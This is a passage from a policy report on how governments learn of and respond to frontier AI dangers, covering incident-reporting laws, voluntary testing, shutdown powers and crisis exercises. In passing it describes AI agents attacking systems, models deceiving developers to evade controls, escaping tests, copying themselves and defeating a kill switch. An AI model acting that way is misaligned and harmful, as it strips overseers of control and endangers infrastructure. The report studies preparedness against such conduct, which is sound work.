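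| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | The office in Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general; in urgent cases, a suitable authority |

The deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. In California, the countdown starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). A company with poor monitoring can therefore obey any of these laws and still report an incident months after it happened.

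On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked that month's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Counting from that date, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, the European code's five-day limit by 25 July, and California's rule by 4 August. Even after the attack, an early report could have helped other companies check whether their agents were doing the same thing.

California's rule might not have applied at all. The state defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

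- someone tampers with or steals a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nobody is known to have been killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, so only the last item in the definition might apply, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether it did. New York uses the same definition. If a hostile government stole the parameters of the best American model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in either state until someone was hurt. The European code is better here because it counts such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach.

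The definition is reasonably meant to keep trivial reports from flooding a small office, but the incidents that give the most warning are usually near misses. In October 2026 three US agencies tried to fill part of this gap with ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get around their controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps.

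The penalties also differ widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for even the smallest company in that category. New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but these fines do not apply to them. Under the EU Act, the Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

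### Testing by agreement

A government learns more from testing a model than from reading a company's summary of it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed legally non-binding agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements with the institute's successor, CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Britain's AISI also relies on voluntary agreements.

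President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second way for the American government to get information from AI developers. It told agencies to design a voluntary review of powerful models. Agencies measure a model's hacking ability with a classified test, and if the model is capable enough, the director of the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. Developers can ask for a designation while a model is still under development.

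The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still meet the order's terms. An earlier draft allowed 90 days (Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026)). The order also designates models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify.

The order rules out compulsory licensing, and outsiders cannot easily judge how well the voluntary system works. The government finalised the details by early August but still had not published them in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither officials nor companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

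The White House Accord of 29 September is broader but looser. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). They have since accepted deadlines for some of this work. The accord's value to government planners depends on who reads the auditor's findings, since officials get no warning if an auditor tells only the company that a model can escape its controls.

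### Evaluators and employees inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things that nobody would put in a report. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues recommended placing government auditors in AI companies, like the inspectors who work permanently at American nuclear plants. They also suggested regular interviews with staff. An interviewer can ask what surprised people that month and learn about things that the designers of a reporting form didn't think to include.

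In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). These evaluators would not be government inspectors, and their usefulness to the state depends on the terms of their access. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to speak would be much less useful than one who can contact a ministry directly. NPR reports that outside evaluators already face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

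From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with their safety frameworks. Law firms disagree about how the state will get the audit report. Skadden writes that the developer must send it to the state within 30 days of receiving it, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the state gets a copy on request. If the second reading is right, officials will have to know when to ask. A yearly audit is too slow to warn of a new capability, but it could show that a company has not set up the monitoring it promised.

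When a company withholds information, the government's last resort is its employees. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which worried staff never warn the government because they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. California law addresses part of this problem by protecting employees who report to the state attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to being punished, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

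These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), while Illinois's creates confidential channels for employees (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).

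A public warning can attract attention without giving officials much to act on. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as CBS News reports. This describes opinion inside the industry, but an emergency planner would learn more from a note specifying a model, a test and a date. A hotline helps most if the person who answers knows enough to ask for those details, which is why Wasil and colleagues wanted specialists to staff it.

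### Is voluntary access good enough?

Governments can arrange voluntary access faster than they can pass and enforce a law. The first US institute signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic about six months after it was formally established. New York, by contrast, passed its law in 2025, amended it in 2026 and will begin to enforce it in 2027. Testers can also change their tests with each new model, while changing a legal definition may take years.

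Trust can also affect how much developers tell governments. Engineers who think of government testers as colleagues may mention a strange result before they understand it. If anything they say could lead to a fine, they might say only what the law requires. Testers with access to the model can also check a company's claims themselves, while an office that receives only a quarterly summary may be unable to.

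A company can stop cooperating when it becomes inconvenient, which is also when officials most need information. The company also chooses which version of a model testers see, how long they have it and which safeguards are switched off. A tester who gets an early version for three days may miss a danger that a longer test would find. Even with full access, test results may not hold outside the test setting, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR.

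Governments can abuse a voluntary system too. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A company in such a dispute has reason to be careful about what it shares with the government.

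Some developers say they would accept more binding rules. OpenAI has called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee in October that "governments must set the rules", LBC reports. The Decoder notes that compulsory testing would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI's proposal could still be sound, but these possible effects are a reason to examine its details closely.

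Laws and voluntary agreements seem to work best together. The law can require a company to send a short, prompt notice when it finds a listed capability, while agreements provide the detailed testing that follows. Officials can check how much they depend on goodwill by asking what they would still learn if the most important company stopped cooperating tomorrow. Britain faced this question in practice in September 2026.

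### Countries without a leading developer

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

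Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

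In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Bloomberg described this as a reversal of the American policy (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and Narayan did not list all the models it had received (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). It is therefore uncertain whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

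A short delay in getting access to a model can take away a good part of an ally's warning time. If AISI normally gets a model 30 days before release, and criminals can download an equivalent four months after release, Britain has about 152 days to prepare. Without early access it has about 122, a fifth less. Britain may still benefit somewhat from an American review, because when US agencies get a flaw in common software fixed, British users can install the same update. But a British hospital may run software that no American agency thought to test.

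Britain got its access back partly because AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind and companies value its tests. Most countries have neither such an institute nor a minister who can lobby the White House with much chance of success. Even Australia, which had far closer ties with Washington than most governments do, heard of an AI agent's access to its Medicare portal 84 days late.

The EU requires companies to give notice as a condition of selling in its market. This works because companies want European customers. A country with few customers has less leverage, and a company can respond by releasing its best model there late or not at all. Smaller countries could ask for less. For example, a government might require any company that sells AI to its public services to name a contact who can be reached by phone at night and to report any incident that affects the country's systems.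 New York already requires large developers to name three contacts for official inquiries.

Countries can also test models themselves once the models are public, and share the work. If ten governments each tested a new open-weight model for a different danger, all ten could have the full set of results in the time one test takes. They would depend less on what a company or an ally chose to tell them, though they would gain no warning before release.

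### Foreign programmes and the US–China channel

Reporting laws reveal little about a rival state's secret programme, so governments depend on intelligence agencies, which can look for large data centres in satellite images, track chip purchases, read research papers, recruit insiders and intercept messages. Most of these methods reveal a programme's size better than its results. For example, satellite images can show that a data centre has doubled in size, but not that a model inside it can break encryption.

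Chinese developers make part of this work easier by releasing strong open-weight models, which foreign institutes can download and test. But the best public Chinese model may not be the best one in China, because an unreleased model could be well ahead of it, as happens in American companies. A government could also spy on an ally's companies, but the ally may respond by ending voluntary access that is more useful than anything the spies could learn.

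On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be most valuable when nobody knows who is behind an attack. For example, AI agents might start breaking into Chinese power companies from American servers. If the US government can tell China within an hour that the agents escaped from a company's test, and explain how to block them, China is less likely to treat the attack as an act of war.

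Governments can share over a fast line only what they already know and are willing to admit. OpenAI needed nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so if Beijing had called the White House on the third day, it might have received an honest but false denial. The line therefore depends on companies reporting incidents quickly. Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the answer, which would be easier if officials on both sides had already used the line for smaller incidents.

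### How information fails to become warning

AI developers' reports can go to an office where nobody can interpret them. In California they go to emergency managers, and in New York to a new office inside a financial regulator. Both offices know how to handle confidential information and urgent calls. But a statement that a model "completed 14 of 20 steps in an internal replication test" means little to someone who has never run such a test, and the company may not explain it unless pressed. If officials file report after report without asking the company any questions, they may not understand what they are reading, and a reviewer could check for this by counting the questions they ask.

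Secrecy can keep a report away from the people who could use it. California limits its internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Its law allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's law explicitly allows officials to share both. The caution is understandable, because criminals could learn what to try from a leaked summary, and a rival could learn how a model works. Officials can often remove that danger by separating the warning from the evidence. A hospital needs to know which machines to disconnect and by when, but not which model found the flaw or how.

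Information can also be split between agencies. In California, companies send incident reports to the emergency office, while the law directs protected employees to the attorney general or a federal authority. The law lets officials share both kinds of report but does not require them to compare the two, even when a company calls an incident minor and an employee calls it serious.

A wider definition of an incident would catch more near misses but produce many more reports. Suppose an office receives 40 reports a week, only one of which matters, and its specialists can study 10. If they choose at random, they have a 25 per cent chance of studying the important report. If they choose after a quick first reading of all 40, the chance might rise to 80 per cent without any extra specialists. A useful reporting form would therefore ask questions that help with sorting, such as whether the model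 acted without instructions, whether it reached anyone else's systems and whether it is still running.

The effects of these weaknesses multiply. Suppose a company recognises a dangerous capability 80 per cent of the time and reports it promptly in 80 per cent of those cases. If the government office understands half of those reports and passes on half of the ones it understands, only 16 per cent of dangerous capabilities produce a warning that reaches someone who can act. Raising both of the office's rates to 90 per cent would bring the total to about 52 per cent, without any change in the law or in how companies behave.

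## Preparing responses and rehearsing them

A warning to the right official helps only if they can do something useful in the time left. That depends on how long each step of the response takes and on what is already in place.

### From alert to effect

After an alert, officials have to confirm that the danger is real, bring together the people who can decide, choose a measure, instruct whoever will carry it out, and make sure it happens. In a hypothetical incident, officials get an alert at one o'clock on a Saturday morning that AI agents have broken into five British organisations. The number of victims doubles every two hours. The best available measure is for essential services to cut their outside connections until engineers can block the agents.

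| Step | Normal practice | With preparation | What officials do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 5 hours | 2 hours | Keep technical staff on call, with a night-time number for each large AI developer |
| Convene | 4 hours | None | Give one duty official the authority to act alone |
| Decide | 2 hours | 30 minutes | Agree on the measure and on the evidence that would justify it |
| Instruct | 3 hours | 30 minutes | Draft the message and test the contact list every month |
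| Carry out | 2 hours | 1 hour | Have each organisation practise disconnecting |
| Total | 16 hours | 4 hours | |

In this example, the agents start with five victims at one in the morning, and the number doubles every two hours. They have reached 20 organisations by five in the morning, when the prepared response takes effect, and 1,280 by five in the afternoon, when the normal response does. A real attack would slow down as it ran out of easy targets, so 1,280 is probably too high. Still, ten repair teams that each need two weeks per victim could restore 20 organisations in a month, while 1,280 would take them nearly five years.

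The other preparations together shorten the response more than giving the duty official authority, which is the change people usually think of first. Authority alone only cuts the response to 12 hours, with 320 victims, because an official with an out-of-date contact list can do little with it. With all the other preparations in place, the response would take eight hours, with 80 victims, even if it still included a four-hour wait for ministers to gather.

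Preparation makes this response four times as fast, but agents that spread four times as fast would cancel that gain and reach 1,280 organisations within the four hours. Against such an attack, only measures that need no human decision during the attack help, such as a network already divided into sections or software that cuts a connection automatically. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) acknowledges that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

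The duty official will sometimes disconnect services over a false alarm. Ministers can limit the damage by having disconnection orders lapse after six hours unless a minister renews them, and by listing systems the official may not disconnect, such as emergency telephone lines. They should probably make hard-to-reverse decisions themselves, such as publicly accusing another country.

Wasil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that governments could also lose time getting a warning from the person who receives it to someone who can act on it. A junior official might not know whom to tell. A senior one might dismiss the report, because "the model is very good at AI research" does not sound like an emergency to someone who has never thought about where that could lead. Their proposals included regular drills, a clear division of responsibilities between agencies, and written plans with flowcharts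 and contact details for AI companies and computing providers.

They also listed what the US government should do in the first 48 hours after detecting an uncontrolled acceleration of AI research inside a company: halt development of the dangerous system, secure its parameters against theft, and gather AI and security experts. That schedule suits an emergency that builds over days or weeks in one place. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, and borrows Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." A government could use the 48-hour list if it noticed the problem during the gradual stage, but would need something closer to the four-hour version if it noticed only during the sudden one.

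### What takes years, months and hours

Replacing old equipment and building the means to spot a new disease both take years, so the work has to begin before any warning. Britain published a biological security strategy in 2023 and expects to meet its medium-term commitments, including a £1.83 billion network of biosecurity centres, by 2028, according to Defence Online. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better disease surveillance among the capabilities to build in advance. Such surveillance is one of the clearest no-regrets measures, because it would also find a natural outbreak.

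Fixing software flaws takes weeks or months. In two British pilots, officials used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and the government is extending the programme. That work is useful against any attacker, and it is one of the few cases where better AI also helps governments respond faster.

Legislation belongs in this group only when it passes quickly. The earliest papers on UK Parliament's list for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill date from 12 November 2025. MPs debated new clauses the following June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and the bill was still not law at the end of November 2026. Parliament can pass an emergency bill in days when nearly everyone agrees, but members then have little time to notice mistakes. Open models have been catching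 up with closed ones within months, so if a minister waits until a dangerous closed model appears before asking for a new power, criminals will probably have an equivalent model before the power exists.

Officials can isolate a network, block an account or take a service offline within hours, but most of these measures depend on earlier work that takes much longer. For example, a hospital that runs its scanners, patient records and email on a single network cannot isolate the scanners without cutting off everything else, and dividing the network may take a year.

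### General resilience or a plan for AI

Britain plans for consequences that many emergencies share. This approach suits much of the damage AI could do, since a hospital that loses its computers needs paper records whether an AI agent or a burst pipe caused the failure. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy, because damaging incidents may keep happening in a world full of AI agents. Planners have probably imagined the wrong incident, and general resilience works even if they have.

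An AI system could copy itself to another data centre or read the emails in which engineers discuss how to stop it, so responders need some instructions specific to AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that a lot of research covers how to prevent loss of control, but very little covers what to do once it has happened. His framework covers both containing the system and neutralising the threat, and the infrastructure and institutions that keep an incident from becoming a catastrophe. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers and governments build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

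China has added AI to its existing emergency response system. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), it classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and other national emergencies, and a national technical committee issued a separate guide on emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. Using the existing system gives officials a familiar chain of command, though it is unclear how well they would understand the AI aspects of an emergency.

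The American and British positions were less settled. CNAS (2025) described the US government's AI Action Plan as an ambitious foundation that left open questions about who had the authority to do what. In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations across the British government for a loss of control of AI. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended, but he named no coordinating mechanism.

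A sensible compromise is a general emergency plan with a short AI annex. The annex would set out who can judge whether a model is behind an incident, how to reach its developer and the company whose computers it runs on, which connections to cut first, and what evidence to keep. Somebody would have to check it often. The department that introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill no longer exists, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* points out, so a contact list from the start of 2026 could already list the wrong ministry.

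General resilience should also include the ability to manage without AI. The AI Security Institute has a team that studies, among other things, over-reliance on AI in services such as energy grids and telecommunications (AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*). If a grid operator can no longer balance supply and demand without AI, switching off a misbehaving model may cause a blackout, so ministers will hesitate to order it even if they have the power to do so.

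### The British argument over a shutdown power

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates security rules for essential services such as hospitals, utilities and data centres. Several members of Parliament tried to use it to give ministers the power to shut down AI systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" to close data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency" (UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment*). His supporters had in mind an AI system that put lives, essential services or national security at catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

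Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar proposal in the House of Lords at the start of September 2026. Its supporters saw it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). He wanted it to stop a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown".

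The government refused later that month, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). The government argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them abroad. It added that companies are responsible for making their products safe, and that any further measures would have to be proportionate.

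The first reason is strong when the system is abroad or anyone can download it. A British order would probably not have reached the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because an American company was running them. The reason is much weaker when a dangerous system is running in a British data centre and the operator refuses to stop it or does not answer the phone. If a quarter of serious incidents involved British data centres, and one operator in ten could not or would not help, the power would matter in one incident in forty. Those cases would be few, but there might be no other quick way to stop the system. An operator who knows that ministers can issue an order is also more likely to agree to a request.

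Others doubt that a shutdown would work. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is in phones, laptops and data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" first. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warned that businesses could lose essential processes overnight (ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at a software company, argues for revoking one system's passwords and network access while everything else keeps running. This is better when responders know which system to cut off. If they know only which building it is in, they may have to choose between closing the building and letting the system run. A well-drafted power would therefore allow responders to cut off a single system or close a building, but require much stronger evidence for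 closing a building.

In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, legislators have focused on the companies. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a different shutdown bill. An American law could cover systems that a British one cannot. This supports the British government's argument that Britain's reach is limited, but it also leaves Britain relying on Congress.

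British ministers were open to some emergency powers. In early September they were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). They had also proposed amendments that would let a minister order an essential service to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's product if it could endanger national security. The order would go to the customer, such as a hospital, so it would work even if the supplier were in California and ministers could not switch off the AI system themselves.

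Several details in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) affect how quickly ministers could act. A second senior minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, could give the order if the first were unavailable. Ministers would have to consult the customer and the supplier only as far as practicable, and could skip this if it would harm national security. But they could give orders only to organisations covered by regulations that both Houses of Parliament had approved, unless they used an urgent procedure. Including hospitals and data centres in those regulations beforehand would remove one more step during an emergency.

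On 12 October the government announced broader measures. It extended the vulnerability pilots and set the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute to work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It also promised to look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses, and to explore changes to the Bill that would cover loss of control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

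A week later the government took a firmer step, proposing an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, after almost no parliamentary scrutiny. Miller, a security vendor writing for LBC, complained in *Cyber security* that it covered only incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent and left near-miss reporting voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of an incident it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an answer.

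Both criticisms could be fair, because much depends on regulations that ministers have not yet written. Neither critic describes a power to stop a system during an emergency. In the invented incident, the clause would not have helped the duty official at one in the morning, though it might have helped investigators the following week.

### Games and drills

Officials can find some faults in a plan by rehearsing it. The best-known AI exercises are RAND's "Day After AGI" games, in which players face a crisis caused by advanced AI and have about two hours to recommend a response. RAND has run hundreds of them (RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*). Girven, one of the researchers involved, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play, which implies about 13 players per game.

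One RAND report covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. Players had to devise an immediate response and a longer-term one. RAND then collected the problems they raised, along with the capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared courses of action) they thought a government would need. The findings are closer to organised expert opinion than to measurement.

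RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a further set of seven games, which ended in April 2026. Players acted as the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, China was stirring up American anger over AI's safety and the jobs it had displaced, and the campaign escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible. They could not easily tell protest from foreign influence, or a cyberattack from sabotage, in time to make useful decisions. They also noticed that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without a clear channel to the federal government. RAND recommended naming in advance who would lead when a crisis crosses jurisdictions, and forming partnerships with AI developers before one begins.

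Attribution was also the main analytical need in games about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). The real attack on Hugging Face was also slow to trace. It therefore makes sense for planners to prepare first measures that work whoever is responsible. Disconnecting a water company's control system protects it whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped agent. Sanctions and public accusations can wait until investigators have identified the attacker.

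In another scenario, the players' advice depended heavily on how much time they thought they had. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who believed AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever got it first wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials with the same facts could therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagreed about how much time they had. With even a rough agreed estimate of warning time, ministers could at least see where the disagreement lies.

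Games like RAND's cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because they start by assuming that AGI has outpaced governance. They are also a poor guide to how often a real government would fail. The players in the seven games included law students, academics and RAND's own staff as well as former federal officials, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes more realistic exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis.

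A discussion around a table also doesn't test whether response procedures work. Written evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, published by the UK Parliament, distinguishes resilience that organisations have documented from resilience they have exercised, and warns that many response plans have never been tested from beginning to end. An inexpensive test would be to phone 40 essential services at two in the morning without warning and ask each to disconnect one unimportant machine. Officials would learn how many services answered and how many disconnected the machine within the hour, perhaps 28 and 19, which they could not learn from a two-hour discussion.

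Britain has a much larger rehearsal planned for 2027. Operation ALBISTON SHADOW will last several days and involve ministers and hundreds of officials, and the government calls it the largest home defence exercise in decades. It will rehearse the response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as hacking, sabotage and disinformation. The organisers could usefully include an attack that appears to come from a hostile state but turns out to come from a company's escaped AI agents, because officials would need to contact different people in each case. The government is also revising its classified crisis plans, known as the War Books, which officials last updated in 2004.

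OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have reportedly held their own exercises on scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or power and water supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which draws on reporting by Axios. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Some of the planning reportedly concerns how to educate Congress after a disaster, which is a reasonable concern for a company but would do little to help a hospital cope. Governments would gain more from joint exercises, because a company rehearsing alone cannot test whether officials would respond when it contacts them.

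### When readiness does harm

Ministers can use emergency powers for other purposes. Under the proposed British rules on suppliers' products, a minister could forbid an organisation to reveal that it had received an order, if the minister considered secrecy necessary and proportionate for national security. Secrecy makes sense while a hospital removes a dangerous product, because attackers would otherwise learn where to look. But it also prevents outsiders from noticing that a minister has used the power against a company for commercial or political reasons. An expiry date and a compulsory report to a parliamentary committee afterwards would reduce this danger without slowing the first order. Parliament should write such limits before an emergency, because people who think time is short tend to want to remove checks, as some of RAND's players did.

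Strong powers can also drive companies away. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. If she is right, a sweeping shutdown power might make British defenders wait longer for the models that help them find flaws.

False confidence is harder to notice, because everyone involved believes the preparation worked. Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after its "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A government's plan can also fail when it is used. A long run of successful exercises may only mean that they were too easy, so the next one should be harder. A minister can ask when officials last tried the whole sequence, how long it took and what broke.

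Preparations can also alarm a rival. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which the United States nears an AI system that could undermine nuclear deterrence, and a country such as China sees this as a threat to its existence and starts a conflict before the system is finished. Yet for a severe loss-of-control emergency, they suggest nationalising advanced AI development and, if no agreement with China is possible, restricting its access to computing power. To China, those measures could look much like the weapons programme it feared.

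Most of the measures in this section, such as training hospitals to work on paper or watching for new diseases, are unlikely to make other countries feel threatened. A large exercise that names a country as the attacker is more likely to do so, but a government can lower the tension by announcing it well ahead, as armies often do before big manoeuvres. A secret national AI project would be much harder to explain, even through the new US-China channel for AI incidents.

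## Giving horizon scanning a permanent place in government

Response plans go out of date as AI models change, so a government needs people whose regular job is to look ahead. A minister can easily start horizon scanning by asking a few officials for a report, but those officials then return to their usual work. It is much harder to build a unit that still exists five years later and whose warnings change what ministers do.

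### What a scanning unit needs

Suppose an analyst in a government unit learns that an unreleased AI model can find flaws in the software that controls hospital ventilators. She can investigate only if she has a mandate, meaning formal permission to search for such dangers, including those from systems nobody has built yet. She needs technical colleagues to tell her whether the result is real or a quirk of the test. She also needs access to the company's data, because the model is not yet public.

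If the danger is real, the analyst needs a way to reach someone who can give hospitals money or instructions. A duty to reply helps by obliging whoever receives her warning to say, by a set date, what will happen or why nothing will. A minister can still disagree with her.

The unit also needs a budget that continues after the minister who created the unit leaves office. People who can test AI models are easy to lose to companies and slow to replace, so the unit may lose several years of experience if its funding stops for one year.

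### Foresight offices and parliaments

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, part of the Prime Minister's Office, studies developments across all areas of policy and trains ministry officials in foresight methods. An office like this can notice problems that belong to no single ministry. It is less suited to checking technical claims, because a small team that covers ageing, trade and climate cannot also test AI models.

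Policy Horizons Canada does similar work for the Canadian government. In 2024 it published a list of 35 possible disruptions, one of which was AI running wild. Such a list can prompt a department to think about a danger it would otherwise ignore, but it has no effect unless someone there has time to work out what the department should do.

The UK Government Office for Science, which produced the British AI scenarios for 2030, offers other departments scenarios, methods and scientific advice that they would not each have the resources to develop. Officials who ask for help are fairly likely to use it, but a department that doesn't know it has a problem may never ask.

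Finland gives part of the job to its parliament's Committee for the Future, a group of 17 MPs that has been permanent since 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's response. This comes close to a duty to reply, except that parliament answers the government. Opposition parties also have seats on the committee, so work on a subject can continue after a change of government. But the exchange happens only once every four years, which is far too slow to give warning of a new AI model.

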